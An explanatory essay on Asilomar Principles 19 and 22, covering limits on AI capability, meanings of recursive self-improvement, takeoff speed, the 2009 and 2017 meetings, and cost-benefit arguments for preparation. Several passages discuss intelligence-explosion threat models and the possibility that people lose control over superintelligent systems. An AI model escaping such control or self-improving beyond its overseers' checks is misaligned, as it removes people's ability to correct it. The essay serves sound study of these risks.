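# Upper limits on AI capability and recursive self-improvement as long-term risks

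## The two claims about upper limits and self-improvement

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short guidelines on how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence. They came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, and were coordinated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The last five appear under the heading "Longer-term Issues". Two of them deal with questions researchers still argue over: how capable AI could become, and what people should do if AI systems start to improve AI systems.

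The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) state in Principle 19, "Capability Caution", that people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus about them. For example, a ministry that leaves a danger out of its plans because its advisers feel sure no machine will ever manage the task involved will be unprepared if they are wrong. Read strictly, the principle also rules out certainty that AI has no upper limit, since that is a strong assumption too. One can therefore accept Capability Caution without predicting superhuman machines.

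Principle 22, "Recursive Self-Improvement", requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. It doesn't specify the measures or how rapid the increase must be before they apply. The word "designed" also makes the principle's scope unclear. If a company sells a coding assistant to the public and its own engineers use it to build the next version, the assistant is part of a loop in which AI improves AI, even though nobody designed it to improve itself.

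### Kinds of ceiling

A capability ceiling is a level of performance that AI cannot pass, whether in one task or in general. Almost everyone in this debate thinks AI's improvement has some limit, but they disagree about which ceiling AI would reach first and how far away it is.

Some upper limits on AI capability are physical. In *The Singularity*, a standard reference for these arguments, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) points out that improvement cannot continue forever if the accepted laws of physics are right, or even if energy is merely finite. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them or test ideas about them. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute they need to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training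 compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, think it could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it hits physical limits. Even the low end of that range is a factor of a hundred billion billion. The estimate does not cover how much capability each extra order of magnitude would add.

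Other limits are mathematical. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt, and no amount of hardware changes that. Many more problems are solvable in principle but would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord adds limits that would hold even for a perfect reasoner. It would still have to run experiments to learn facts about the world, it could lose a game in which its opponent starts far enough ahead, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Most of these limits apply to people as well, so they do not show that AI must stop anywhere near the human level.

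Practical ceilings come from data, compute and money. Ord distinguishes between the limits of the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the available training data. Those data contain little about skills that people do not put into words. In the Anthropic essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark say that chip factories, electricity grids and the links between chips may expand too slowly. Somebody may invent or buy a way past a practical ceiling, unlike a physical one. It is often better to call a practical ceiling a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits progress however plentiful the other inputs are. A bottleneck may slow AI down for years without determining how capable it finally becomes.

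A single task can also have an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, perfect play against a perfect opponent ends in a draw, and a vastly more intelligent player can do no better. Engineering tasks can have similar limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency, so a human or machine can at most double its speed.

A task ceiling can also be partly an effect of the scale used to measure performance. Suppose an AI system goes from failing one job in a hundred to failing one in a thousand. Its success rate rises only from 99% to 99.9%, so it seems to have reached a limit, but the average number of jobs per failure has grown tenfold. Ord uses these two measures to show that one can go to infinity when the other reaches 100%. We couldn't infer from either result whether the system could do a different kind of job.

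The long-term risk depends far more on how high a general ceiling on AI capability is than on whether one exists. If the ceiling were slightly above the best human experts, people would be dealing with something like large numbers of very good colleagues, but a ceiling far above them would allow systems whose work no person could check unaided. Chalmers considers whether humans are already at "a limit point in intelligence space", either because nothing could be more intelligent or because no easy path leads upward from minds like ours. He also considers whether people can build intelligence only up to their own level. He finds none of these possibilities very plausible, partly because human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limits on intelligence.

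That reasoning is a good argument against a physical ceiling at the human level, but a weaker one against a practical ceiling, since physics may allow far more capability than any available method can achieve. Ord makes the related point that self-improving systems might stall well below the limits of intelligence itself because of limitations in the AI that started the process.

### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

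The phrase is older than any system it could describe, and writers now use it for at least three different things.

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" most broadly, to cover every arrangement in which AI contributes to building better AI, from cases where humans still do nearly all the work to cases where they do none. He includes systems that edit their own files, systems that build new systems from scratch, and loops whose gains "quickly fizzle out". By this standard, recursive self-improvement has begun, because AI systems already write code for their successors.

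Favaro and Clark reserve the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. "We are not there yet," they write in the Anthropic essay, adding that it is not inevitable. The general press picked up this meaning in June 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) described a future in which each version of Claude builds the next.

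Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, find the existing usage so inconsistent that they base their analysis on a different idea, self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress meets this definition if its growth rate keeps rising as the technology improves, even when outside inputs such as human researchers and computing hardware stay fixed.

Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration. AI could take over every research job and progress could still slow down, if each new idea is harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 moved straight from machines that design machines to an "intelligence explosion". Progress could also accelerate at a laboratory that always kept the same thousand researchers, provided that each generation of AI made them productive enough.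 Evidence about the share of research that AI does is therefore not yet evidence that acceleration is self-sustaining.

From here on, "recursive self-improvement" means a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next, even if humans still do part of the work. This broad meaning is close to Ord's. An "intelligence explosion" is a rapid escalation of AI capability driven by this process, roughly as Davidson and colleagues use the term. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability that reaches infinity at a finite date, a mathematical possibility that Ord calls "singular growth".

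### Self-improving does not mean unlimited

Intelligence can stay below a fixed limit even if each AI system builds a better one. Chalmers gives a simple example in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, which yields 2.5% in the one after that, and so on. Every generation is better than the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are, because the product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never passes about 1.21.

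If each round adds 10% instead, capability rises by 33% after three rounds and reaches 6.7 times its starting level after twenty. The two processes look identical after one round and are hard to tell apart after two, when the total gains are 15.5% and 21%.

Whether shrinking gains produce a ceiling depends on how fast they shrink. If the second round adds half of 10%, the third a third of 10%, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total eventually grows past any limit, though it takes more than 600 rounds to double.

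| Gain in each round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.33 | 2.59 | 6.73 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 | About 1.21 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.42 | None, but very slow |

Three rounds of noisy data would not be enough to tell the last two rows apart, even though only one has a ceiling. The difference also hardly matters in practice, since both are nearly flat after twenty rounds. A forecaster would care much more about the gap between these two rows and the first.

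The arithmetic also depends on "10% more capable" having a clear meaning. It has one for algorithmic efficiency, where a 10% gain means getting the same result with about 9% less compute. The meaning is much less clear for intelligence. Ord's example is chess, where Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had noticed the same difficulty, and he restricts his argument to measures that agree reasonably well with what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

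The distinction between recursive and unlimited improvement matters in the technical literature too. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) write that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" "are different claims". They surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of software tests. Once the software passes every test, the tests can't guide further improvement. In open-ended self-improvement, the system would also change the standard or the mechanism by which it improves.

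### Why the two claims belong together

The danger of recursive self-improvement depends on how far AI capability can rise above its starting point. If general capability tops out near the level of systems that people can already supervise, a loop of AI improving AI stops there and is close to harmless. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version of this in which algorithmic efficiency accelerates but capability does not, because there is a hard ceiling on what models can do. The result would be cheaper AI of the same quality. This would not be entirely harmless, since cheaper AI means many more copies, and Favaro and Clark expect major changes in the world even if capability froze at its mid-2026 level.

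A high upper limit is a less urgent concern if AI has no way to reach it soon. If AI could in principle go far beyond human ability but each step took human researchers a decade, there would be time to study each new system before the next one arrived. Recursive self-improvement could eliminate that time. So could growth in compute, because companies can buy more of it and better AI earns money to pay for still more.

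Researchers use the term "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Estimates of its length vary widely. In 2010, Chalmers cautiously estimated that each step beyond human level would come "within decades." He thought "within years" was not unreasonable, and noted that some people expected the last step to take days.

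A takeoff could cause trouble without being explosive. Ord asks what would happen if AI made its own development ten times faster and the speedup stayed constant. Each year would bring ten years of progress at the old human pace, so a regulator who needed three years to write a rule would finish it after thirty years' worth of change in the technology.

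## How the claims entered AI principle sets, 2009 to 2019

A group of AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2009, eight years before the larger conference there that produced the 23 principles. They discussed self-improving machines and came away sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had set up the group in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) reported that he felt the field would eventually have to make some sort of statement, because people outside it were so concerned about intelligent machines.

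### The 2009 panel

According to AAAI, the panel had 25 members, 19 of whom met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. Nearly all were working AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Manuela Veloso and Sebastian Thrun. Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Their brief mentioned I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and the "singularity" of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who thought the rise of smarter-than-human machines would end the human era.

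*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group that examined these ideas wanted researchers to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to nearer problems. The report itself gives little of that explanation. It comes closest in remarking that AI had progressed fairly gracefully, at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

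Some panellists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a way to classify accelerating intelligences, to help people judge how likely each kind was. That is hard to reconcile with the advice to reassure the public, because researchers were in a weak position to call the event improbable if they hadn't settled what it would be. They may have had the most dramatic versions in mind. The New York Times reported that they discounted highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that a mind might arise spontaneously from the internet, neither of which describes a loop in which AI tools help engineers build better AI tools.

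The panel was not unanimous. David McAllester, who chaired the group on pace and control, which looked into the intelligence explosion, expected what he called an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer repeatedly turns itself into a better version. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2009), who disagreed with him, reported on his blog that McAllester thought computers could outthink humans within a couple of decades and would certainly do so eventually.

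In 2014 Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a programme of studies that would run for a hundred years. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) included loss of control and the intelligence explosion among its possible topics. Horvitz allowed that researchers might show the feared outcomes were infeasible, or might find ways to make them less likely. This position was more open than the 2009 advice to tell people not to worry.

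### Why opinion had shifted by 2015

By the time the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in 2015, Selman was describing a quite different mood among his colleagues. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, he recalls that its members saw no great urgency and thought the warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

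His main reason was that machines had started to see and hear. For decades, researchers had built methods for planning, search and reasoning that needed a description of the surroundings, but no system could supply one. In Selman's view, even Stanley, the self-driving car that Thrun's team built in 2005, drove more or less blind. Once neural networks could turn images and sound into usable descriptions, engineers could connect them to the older methods.

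Selman added that almost nobody had predicted this. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had moved on. The networks had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Experts had blamed the method for a limit that came at least partly from a shortage of both, which is a good reason to be wary of expert opinion about the limits of AI. The episode is much weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement. A program's ability to recognise a chair does not help anyone design a better program, and Selman offered no evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

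Selman also listed things machines still couldn't do, such as working out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". Readers know at once that "it" is the table, but Selman thought it was still unknown whether AI could acquire that sort of common sense.

He saw no agreement on what to do. Horvitz had chosen Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to set rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Selman thought the comparison was limited. The biologists' experiments posed an immediate danger to laboratory staff and the public, and physical containment did much to reduce it. AI researchers had no equivalent of a sealed laboratory. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems themselves, such as provable constraints on their behaviour or a separate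 AI module that monitors a system as it runs.

### How the 2017 conference arrived at its list

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drew up the principles. They read existing reports on the promise and dangers of AI, made a long list of opinions on how people should manage the technology, and condensed it by looking for overlaps. Before the conference they surveyed participants and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added several principles and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then polled all attendees on every version and adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of attendees.

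The 90% threshold is a high bar for any single principle, but the poll doesn't establish that 90% of attendees endorsed the whole document. Up to a tenth of them could have opposed each principle. If a different tenth had opposed each of ten principles, nobody at the conference would have supported all 23, though the opponents surely overlapped much more than in this extreme case.

A poll of this kind also favours wording that people with opposite expectations can accept. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, an attendee's account, calls most of the drafts "generic platitudes" and describes a lunch session where some guests rolled their eyes and others became deeply invested in the argument. The blogger also thought the conference had convinced everyone that everyone valued safety research, whether or not they all did.

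The organisers put recursive self-improvement on the programme as an open question. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a panel titled "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?" on 4 January, at a workshop for the institute's grant recipients just before the main conference. The panellists were Selman, Stefano Ermon, Katja Grace, Andrew Critch, Ramana Kumar, Bas Steunebrink and Toby Walsh. The panel is evidence that the organisers took all three answers seriously, but the programme has no recording of the discussion, so we can't tell from it which answer the speakers favoured.

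Several people who later shaped the takeoff debate were at Asilomar that week. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on risks from superhuman AI, became the best-known advocate of a fast takeoff. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, became the best-known advocate of a slower one. Dario Amodei, also then at OpenAI, later led Anthropic. David Chalmers and William MacAskill also attended, as did Toby Ord and Jack Clark, whose 2026 writings on self-improvement appear in the previous section. The institute had also included people from the sceptical 2009 AAAI panel. Eight of the panel's 25 members attended, and Horvitz and Selman sat on the scientific organising committee.

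### Who was missing

The significance of the 90% agreement depends on who attended the 2017 conference, and Google, DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI all had people there. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the process was unrepresentative and that the biologists' conference of 1975 was a poor model to copy. They say "Asilomar" has become shorthand for a procedure in which the people who develop a technology decide which of its dangers deserve discussion, and the public learns the outcome afterwards. They point out that a follow-up meeting of scientists, lawyers and ethicists in 2000 had already judged the original model out of date, partly because genetics had become a business. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, warned in 2008 that such efforts come too late once company scientists dominate a field.

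Blue and Hogan also object to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a priority today. They believe it led the institute to dwell on speculative catastrophes while AI was already harming people through surveillance, discrimination and lost privacy.

They get some of the facts wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, but Conn's list names roughly 157 people. They say Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, was absent, though her name is on that list. They also complain that human rights organisations were missing, but Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union both spoke on the policy panel. The example they give of a missing organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute, did not exist until Timnit Gebru founded it in 2021.

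The central complaint still holds after these corrections. Attendance was by invitation, and outsiders could sign the finished text but not change it. Bill Hibbard, who had written on AI safety and attended the Puerto Rico conference, was not invited to Asilomar. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, refused to sign because the principles didn't require developers to disclose what their advanced systems were for and how they worked. He argued that without this disclosure, the public would have to trust a technological elite to interpret some very ambiguous sentences.

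The organisers' defence, which Gizmodo Australia reported when the principles came out, was that they hoped to involve a very diverse set of stakeholders but also wanted to ground the process in expert knowledge of AI. Relying on experts is a reasonable way to find out what might go wrong technically, but it's less persuasive as a way to decide which problems should come first, and Blue and Hogan's criticism is strongest on this point.

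The narrow choice of guests weakens Capability Caution less than it weakens the other principles, because Capability Caution rests on the absence of a consensus. A wider choice would probably have produced more disagreement about the limits of AI.

### What the wording commits people to

Capability Caution opens with the words "There being no consensus", so its drafters based it on disagreement among experts rather than on evidence about AI. The principle is provisional because its stated reason would disappear if researchers came to agree on where the limits lie. Because experts disagree, it also rules out certainty that no limit exists.

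The institute's own commentary was less careful. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, takes the principle to mean that, until there is concrete evidence of what AI can achieve, "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits". This goes further than the principle, which only warns against some assumptions about limits. One can defend Conn's reading as a rule for planning, just as a town may build its flood wall for a storm that nobody expects. But the difference matters when precautions are expensive, because people who are unsure have to weigh the cost of preparing for very capable AI against the chance that it never comes.

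Some readers found the stronger meaning in the text itself. Hibbard agreed with Principles 19 and 20, which he believed together described AI's "unlimited potential". But Principle 20 says only that advanced AI "could" bring a profound change in the history of life on Earth.

The Capability Caution principle includes no date. Someone who thinks AI will eventually surpass humans at everything, but not before 2100, makes no assumption about an upper limit and can sign it without hesitation. The principle therefore doesn't protect against preparing too late, which may be a more likely mistake than assuming a limit.

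Principle 22, on recursive self-improvement, has firmer language. Most of the 23 principles use "should", and only three use "must": this one, one on privacy and one on catastrophic risks. Yet the drafters didn't say whether companies, governments or researchers must apply the "strict safety and control measures".

They did limit the rule to systems whose self-improvement could be rapid, which exempts, for example, a spam filter that retunes itself every night and gets slightly better. But the word "designed" may also exempt general-purpose models used for AI research, like the coding assistant described earlier, and these matter far more. The conference programme listed "safe self-modification", which concerns programs that rewrite themselves, as one of the workshop's themes. This may explain the gap, because "designed to" would have seemed a natural description to people with such programs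 in mind.

Principle 22 can also be read more broadly, with "system" meaning the whole research process that engineers design, including its models, tests and computers. The principle would then cover a laboratory that deliberately automated its research, even if no single model had self-improvement as its purpose. The text permits this reading but doesn't require it, so a company that wanted to avoid the rule could choose the narrower one.

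Capability Caution also received more public discussion than the principle on recursive self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists a post about the limits of AI, but none with a title about recursive self-improvement.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Everyone Conn interviewed about Capability Caution agreed that people shouldn't assume an upper limit, but they meant different things by it. Ermon and Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, wanted people to be cautious. Guruduth Banavar, a vice president at IBM Research, had nearly the opposite motive. He didn't want anyone to place "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be", because people might then miss some of the benefits. He read the principle as a warning to pessimists about the technology, not as a reason to slow down.

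Francesca Rossi, also of IBM, wanted AI to augment human intelligence instead of replacing it, and said of people and machines working together, "I don't see any upper limit". Taken literally, this is a strong assumption about upper limits, though she offered it in support of a principle that advises against such assumptions. It also concerns what people and AI can do together rather than what AI can do alone. A doctor with an AI assistant might keep getting better at diagnosis even if the assistant could never run a clinic by itself. Dan Weld of the University of Washington accepted the principle's logic but disliked its implied sense of alarm.

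The 90% poll shows that very few attendees were willing to defend a firm upper limit on AI capability. Given these interviews, we can't conclude from the poll that attendees expected superhuman AI, or that those who did would have supported the same precautions.

### What other early documents did with the two claims

Governments and professional bodies were also writing about AI. Three months before Asilomar, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for the Obama administration. The report describes how an intelligence explosion might happen, but the council says in a footnote that it is far from certain such growth is likely, "or even possible". The council also thought it plausible that machine intelligence would keep rising gradually after passing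 the human level.

This is quite close to Capability Caution, because the council didn't assume that AI would stop at human ability. But it did confidently forecast timing, agreeing with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. From this it concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", since the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified.

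That argument works for some policies, such as better security and more research on reliable software, which are worth having in either case. It doesn't work for a measure like Principle 22, which is meant only to control self-improving systems and would be pointless if nobody could build one. The argument also depends heavily on how soon general AI is expected. If it is forty years away, a government can wait to see whether the fears look justified, but if it is ten years away, the government may already need to write the rules.

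MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) nevertheless called the result "very promising", because the council had acknowledged the debate and recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities. This was progress for MIRI, whose main concern many AI researchers had dismissed a few years earlier.

The engineers' association IEEE went further at first. Its draft guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in December 2016, included a section on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. The section was still there a year later, and its first technical issue began with systems that become more capable and act with more autonomy across more domains (outline at Explore AI Ethics, 2017). The First Edition, published in 2019, no longer had a separate chapter on the subject. Its early chapters cover general principles, classical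 ethics, well-being and affective computing, and the later ones cover matters such as personal data, policy and law.

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and pledged to make sure that such systems benefit everyone. A company would hardly adopt that goal if it believed AI capability had a ceiling below human level. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, because it feared a race in the late stages of development with no time for precautions. The Charter does not explicitly mention upper limits or recursive self-improvement, but both would affect how long such a race lasted, and so how much time OpenAI would have to keep its promise.

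In May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, together with Chinese universities and companies, issued the Beijing AI Principles, which encourage continuous research into the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence but have no rule on self-improvement. That same month, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and several others adopted principles on fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. The OECD principles do not mention AGI, limits on capability or self-improvement.

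| Document | How capable AI might become | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| US government report, 2016 | Could pass the human level, but not for decades | Describes an intelligence explosion and doubts it |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Warns against strong assumptions about upper limits | Requires strict controls |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Plans for AI that outperforms people at most paid work | No mention |
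| Beijing principles, 2019 | Encourages research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence | No rule |
| OECD principles, 2019 | No mention | No mention |

The OECD principles had the backing of more governments than any other set, but they gave no guidance on upper limits on AI capability or on recursive self-improvement. OECD members may still have thought the risks were real. They had to agree on a text that dozens of countries could apply to AI systems already in use, and such negotiations tend to drop speculative or contentious material.

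### California's resolutions

The California State Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) endorsed the two claims, along with the other 21 Asilomar principles, as "guiding values" for AI and for public policy. The resolution had 73 sponsors and passed the state Senate by 39 votes to none on 30 August 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called this historic but acknowledged that the principles established no enforceable policies or regulations.

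Five years later, a member of the State Assembly tried to renew the endorsement with an almost identical text. The California State Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) passed the Assembly 74 to 0 but did not advance beyond the Senate's judiciary committee.

The staff analysis for that second attempt suggests that the principles' political success had little to do with the long-term ones among them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023) recommends the principles as protection against problems such as facial recognition, licence-plate readers and social media algorithms. It adds that the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" from AI that several company heads had warned of that May, but it reproduces all 23 principles, including the one that calls for planning for "catastrophic or existential risks".

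## The case for planning without an assumed ceiling

Capability Caution rests on disagreement among experts, which is a weak reason for a policy that might be expensive. Its supporters have offered better reasons. Some concern how to act when nobody knows the limits, and others are reasons to think that any limits lie well above human ability.

### Playing safe

Stefano Ermon, a Stanford computer scientist, thinks it is better not to assume anything about "what we will not be able to achieve", because technology is hard to predict. In *Stefano Ermon Interview* (Conn, 2017), he recalls how people a century ago pictured the future, and thinks they would have found it very hard to imagine what we have today.

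Poor foresight is as good a reason to distrust a confident forecast of superhuman AI as it is to distrust a confident ceiling. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each mistake. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction, and in 1960 Herbert Simon expected machines to do any human work within twenty years. Ermon's point therefore doesn't establish how likely a high ceiling is. His conclusion, "play it safe", also requires one of the two mistakes to be much worse than the other.

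In *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (Conn, 2017), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares AI safety with cryptography, where designers assume the worst case by default. He says people should likewise assume that AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for it, because "If we are wrong we will still be in great shape." He later explained why underestimating AI would be much worse. The owner of a hacked account can get a new password and credit card, but with an existential risk "you only get one chance" (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*).

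In cryptography, planning for the worst case gives a lot of protection for little extra computing. Making an encryption key one bit longer doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key. Going from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key multiplies that work by 2^128, and the person encrypting the file hardly notices the difference. Nobody has found an AI safety measure that adds nearly as much protection for so little effort. Cryptographers also usually plan for an attacker with finite computing power, though far more than anybody has, rather than a maximally capable one, and choose a key long enough to defeat that attacker.

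### What preparation costs

Yampolskiy's argument involves four possible outcomes, depending on whether people prepare and whether the ceiling is low or high. Suppose a high ceiling leads to 1,000 units of damage if nobody has prepared. Preparation brings a loss of 10 units in every case, and halves the damage if the ceiling is high. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter.

| Loss | Low ceiling | High ceiling |
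|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 10 | 10 + 500 = 510 |
| Don't prepare | 0 | 1,000 |

If there is a 5% chance of a high ceiling, the expected loss is 35 with preparation and 50 without it. Preparing is the better choice even though the ceiling is probably low. In general, it is worth preparing if

C < p × e × L

where C is the cost of preparing, p is the chance of a high ceiling, e is the fraction of the damage that preparation prevents, and L is the loss without it. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25.

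Now suppose that preparing causes a loss of 100, perhaps by delaying useful medical AI for several years. Preparing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a high ceiling is above 20%. If the loss is more than 500, preparing is never worthwhile. Yampolskiy leaves out this loss when he remarks that we would "still be in great shape", which treats the top-left cell of the table as zero. If preparing caused no loss, any chance of a high ceiling would justify it.

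Yampolskiy could reply that L is too large for C to matter. He told Conn that even a small probability of existential risk becomes very important once multiplied by all the people affected, and that it is "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI. But if L is large enough to justify any precaution, then by the same reasoning people should give up almost anything to avoid any catastrophe they can't rule out. Some precautions could also make a different catastrophe more likely, for example by delaying a drug that would have stopped a pandemic.

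The size of e is also a problem for him. In the same interview he predicts that people will "lose all control" over superintelligent systems. If he is right, most safety work would prevent very little of the damage, and the preparation most worth funding would be whatever stops or delays such systems, which would probably be expensive.

Dan Weld told Conn that he had reservations about Capability Caution, partly because worry about superhuman AI would distract people from nearer problems, such as job losses or a terrorist who programs an AI system to kill. Researchers and officials have limited time, so this distraction belongs in the cost term, C, even if nobody spends any money.

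Shah and colleagues assume that there is "no human ceiling" on AI capability, so they don't want safety to depend purely on human overseers, who may be unable to judge the work of a system more capable than they are. To limit the cost of preparing, they plan only for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several steps of scaling, and leave more powerful systems for later. They say that adequate protection would become economically infeasible if capabilities were completely unpredictable.

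This keeps the cost finite, but it assumes that general ability rises fairly smoothly as compute and research effort grow. The plan would still work after an occasional surprise in one narrow skill, but it would fail if most skills suddenly made a large jump at once.

### Physical headroom

The other arguments are meant to show that p is not small, and one of them starts from the speed of hardware. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the clock of a computer chip ticks billions of times a second, roughly ten million times faster. Fast nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while signals in wires can move at more than half the speed of light, which is more than 1.5 million times faster.

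There also seems to be a lot of room in energy use. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, works this out for the brain, which runs on about 20 watts at 310 kelvin:

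1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

Twenty watts would therefore pay for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. The figure at room temperature is almost the same.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second are enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. An ideal machine that erased only eight bits per operation could perform nearly 10^21 operations a second on the brain's 20 watts, about a million times Carlsmith's figure. Efficient versions of existing multiplier circuits erase around 500 bits per operation. An ideal machine that erased that many could still perform about 10^19 operations a second on the same power, ten thousand times Carlsmith's figure.

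Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar comparison in *True Sources of Disagreement*. He estimated that one synaptic operation gives off about a million times as much heat as the thermodynamic minimum, and concluded that it ought to be possible to run a brain a million times faster. A commenter pointed out that this minimum applies only to irreversible operations, so a computer that preserved its inputs could in principle use even less energy.

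Existing computers are nowhere near these limits. Carlsmith's figures imply that ten of the graphics chips he uses as a benchmark would supply 10^15 operations a second while drawing 3,000 watts, 150 times the brain's power consumption. He also reports that digital computers used 100,000 to a million times the Landauer minimum energy for each bit they erased, and that experts expected progress to level off between 1,000 and 100,000 times the minimum. Ordinary chips could therefore reach a practical ceiling long before the physical one.

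The absolute limits are further away still. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations a second, though its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Shah and colleagues report that, by Lloyd's estimate, computing power could not keep doubling every 18 months beyond 2250. The doubling could end sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, would lose credibility well before hardware reached any absolute physical limit.

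Some people think the brain is close to the best that hardware can do. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is highly efficient, and a reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes his physics. The outcome matters less than it might seem, because machines don't have to be as energy-efficient as brains. Cannell himself thinks that if we knew the brain's algorithms, a thousand graphics chips could run a thousand brain-sized agents, at perhaps a kilowatt each. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one agent would cost ten cents an hour, far less than a human wage.

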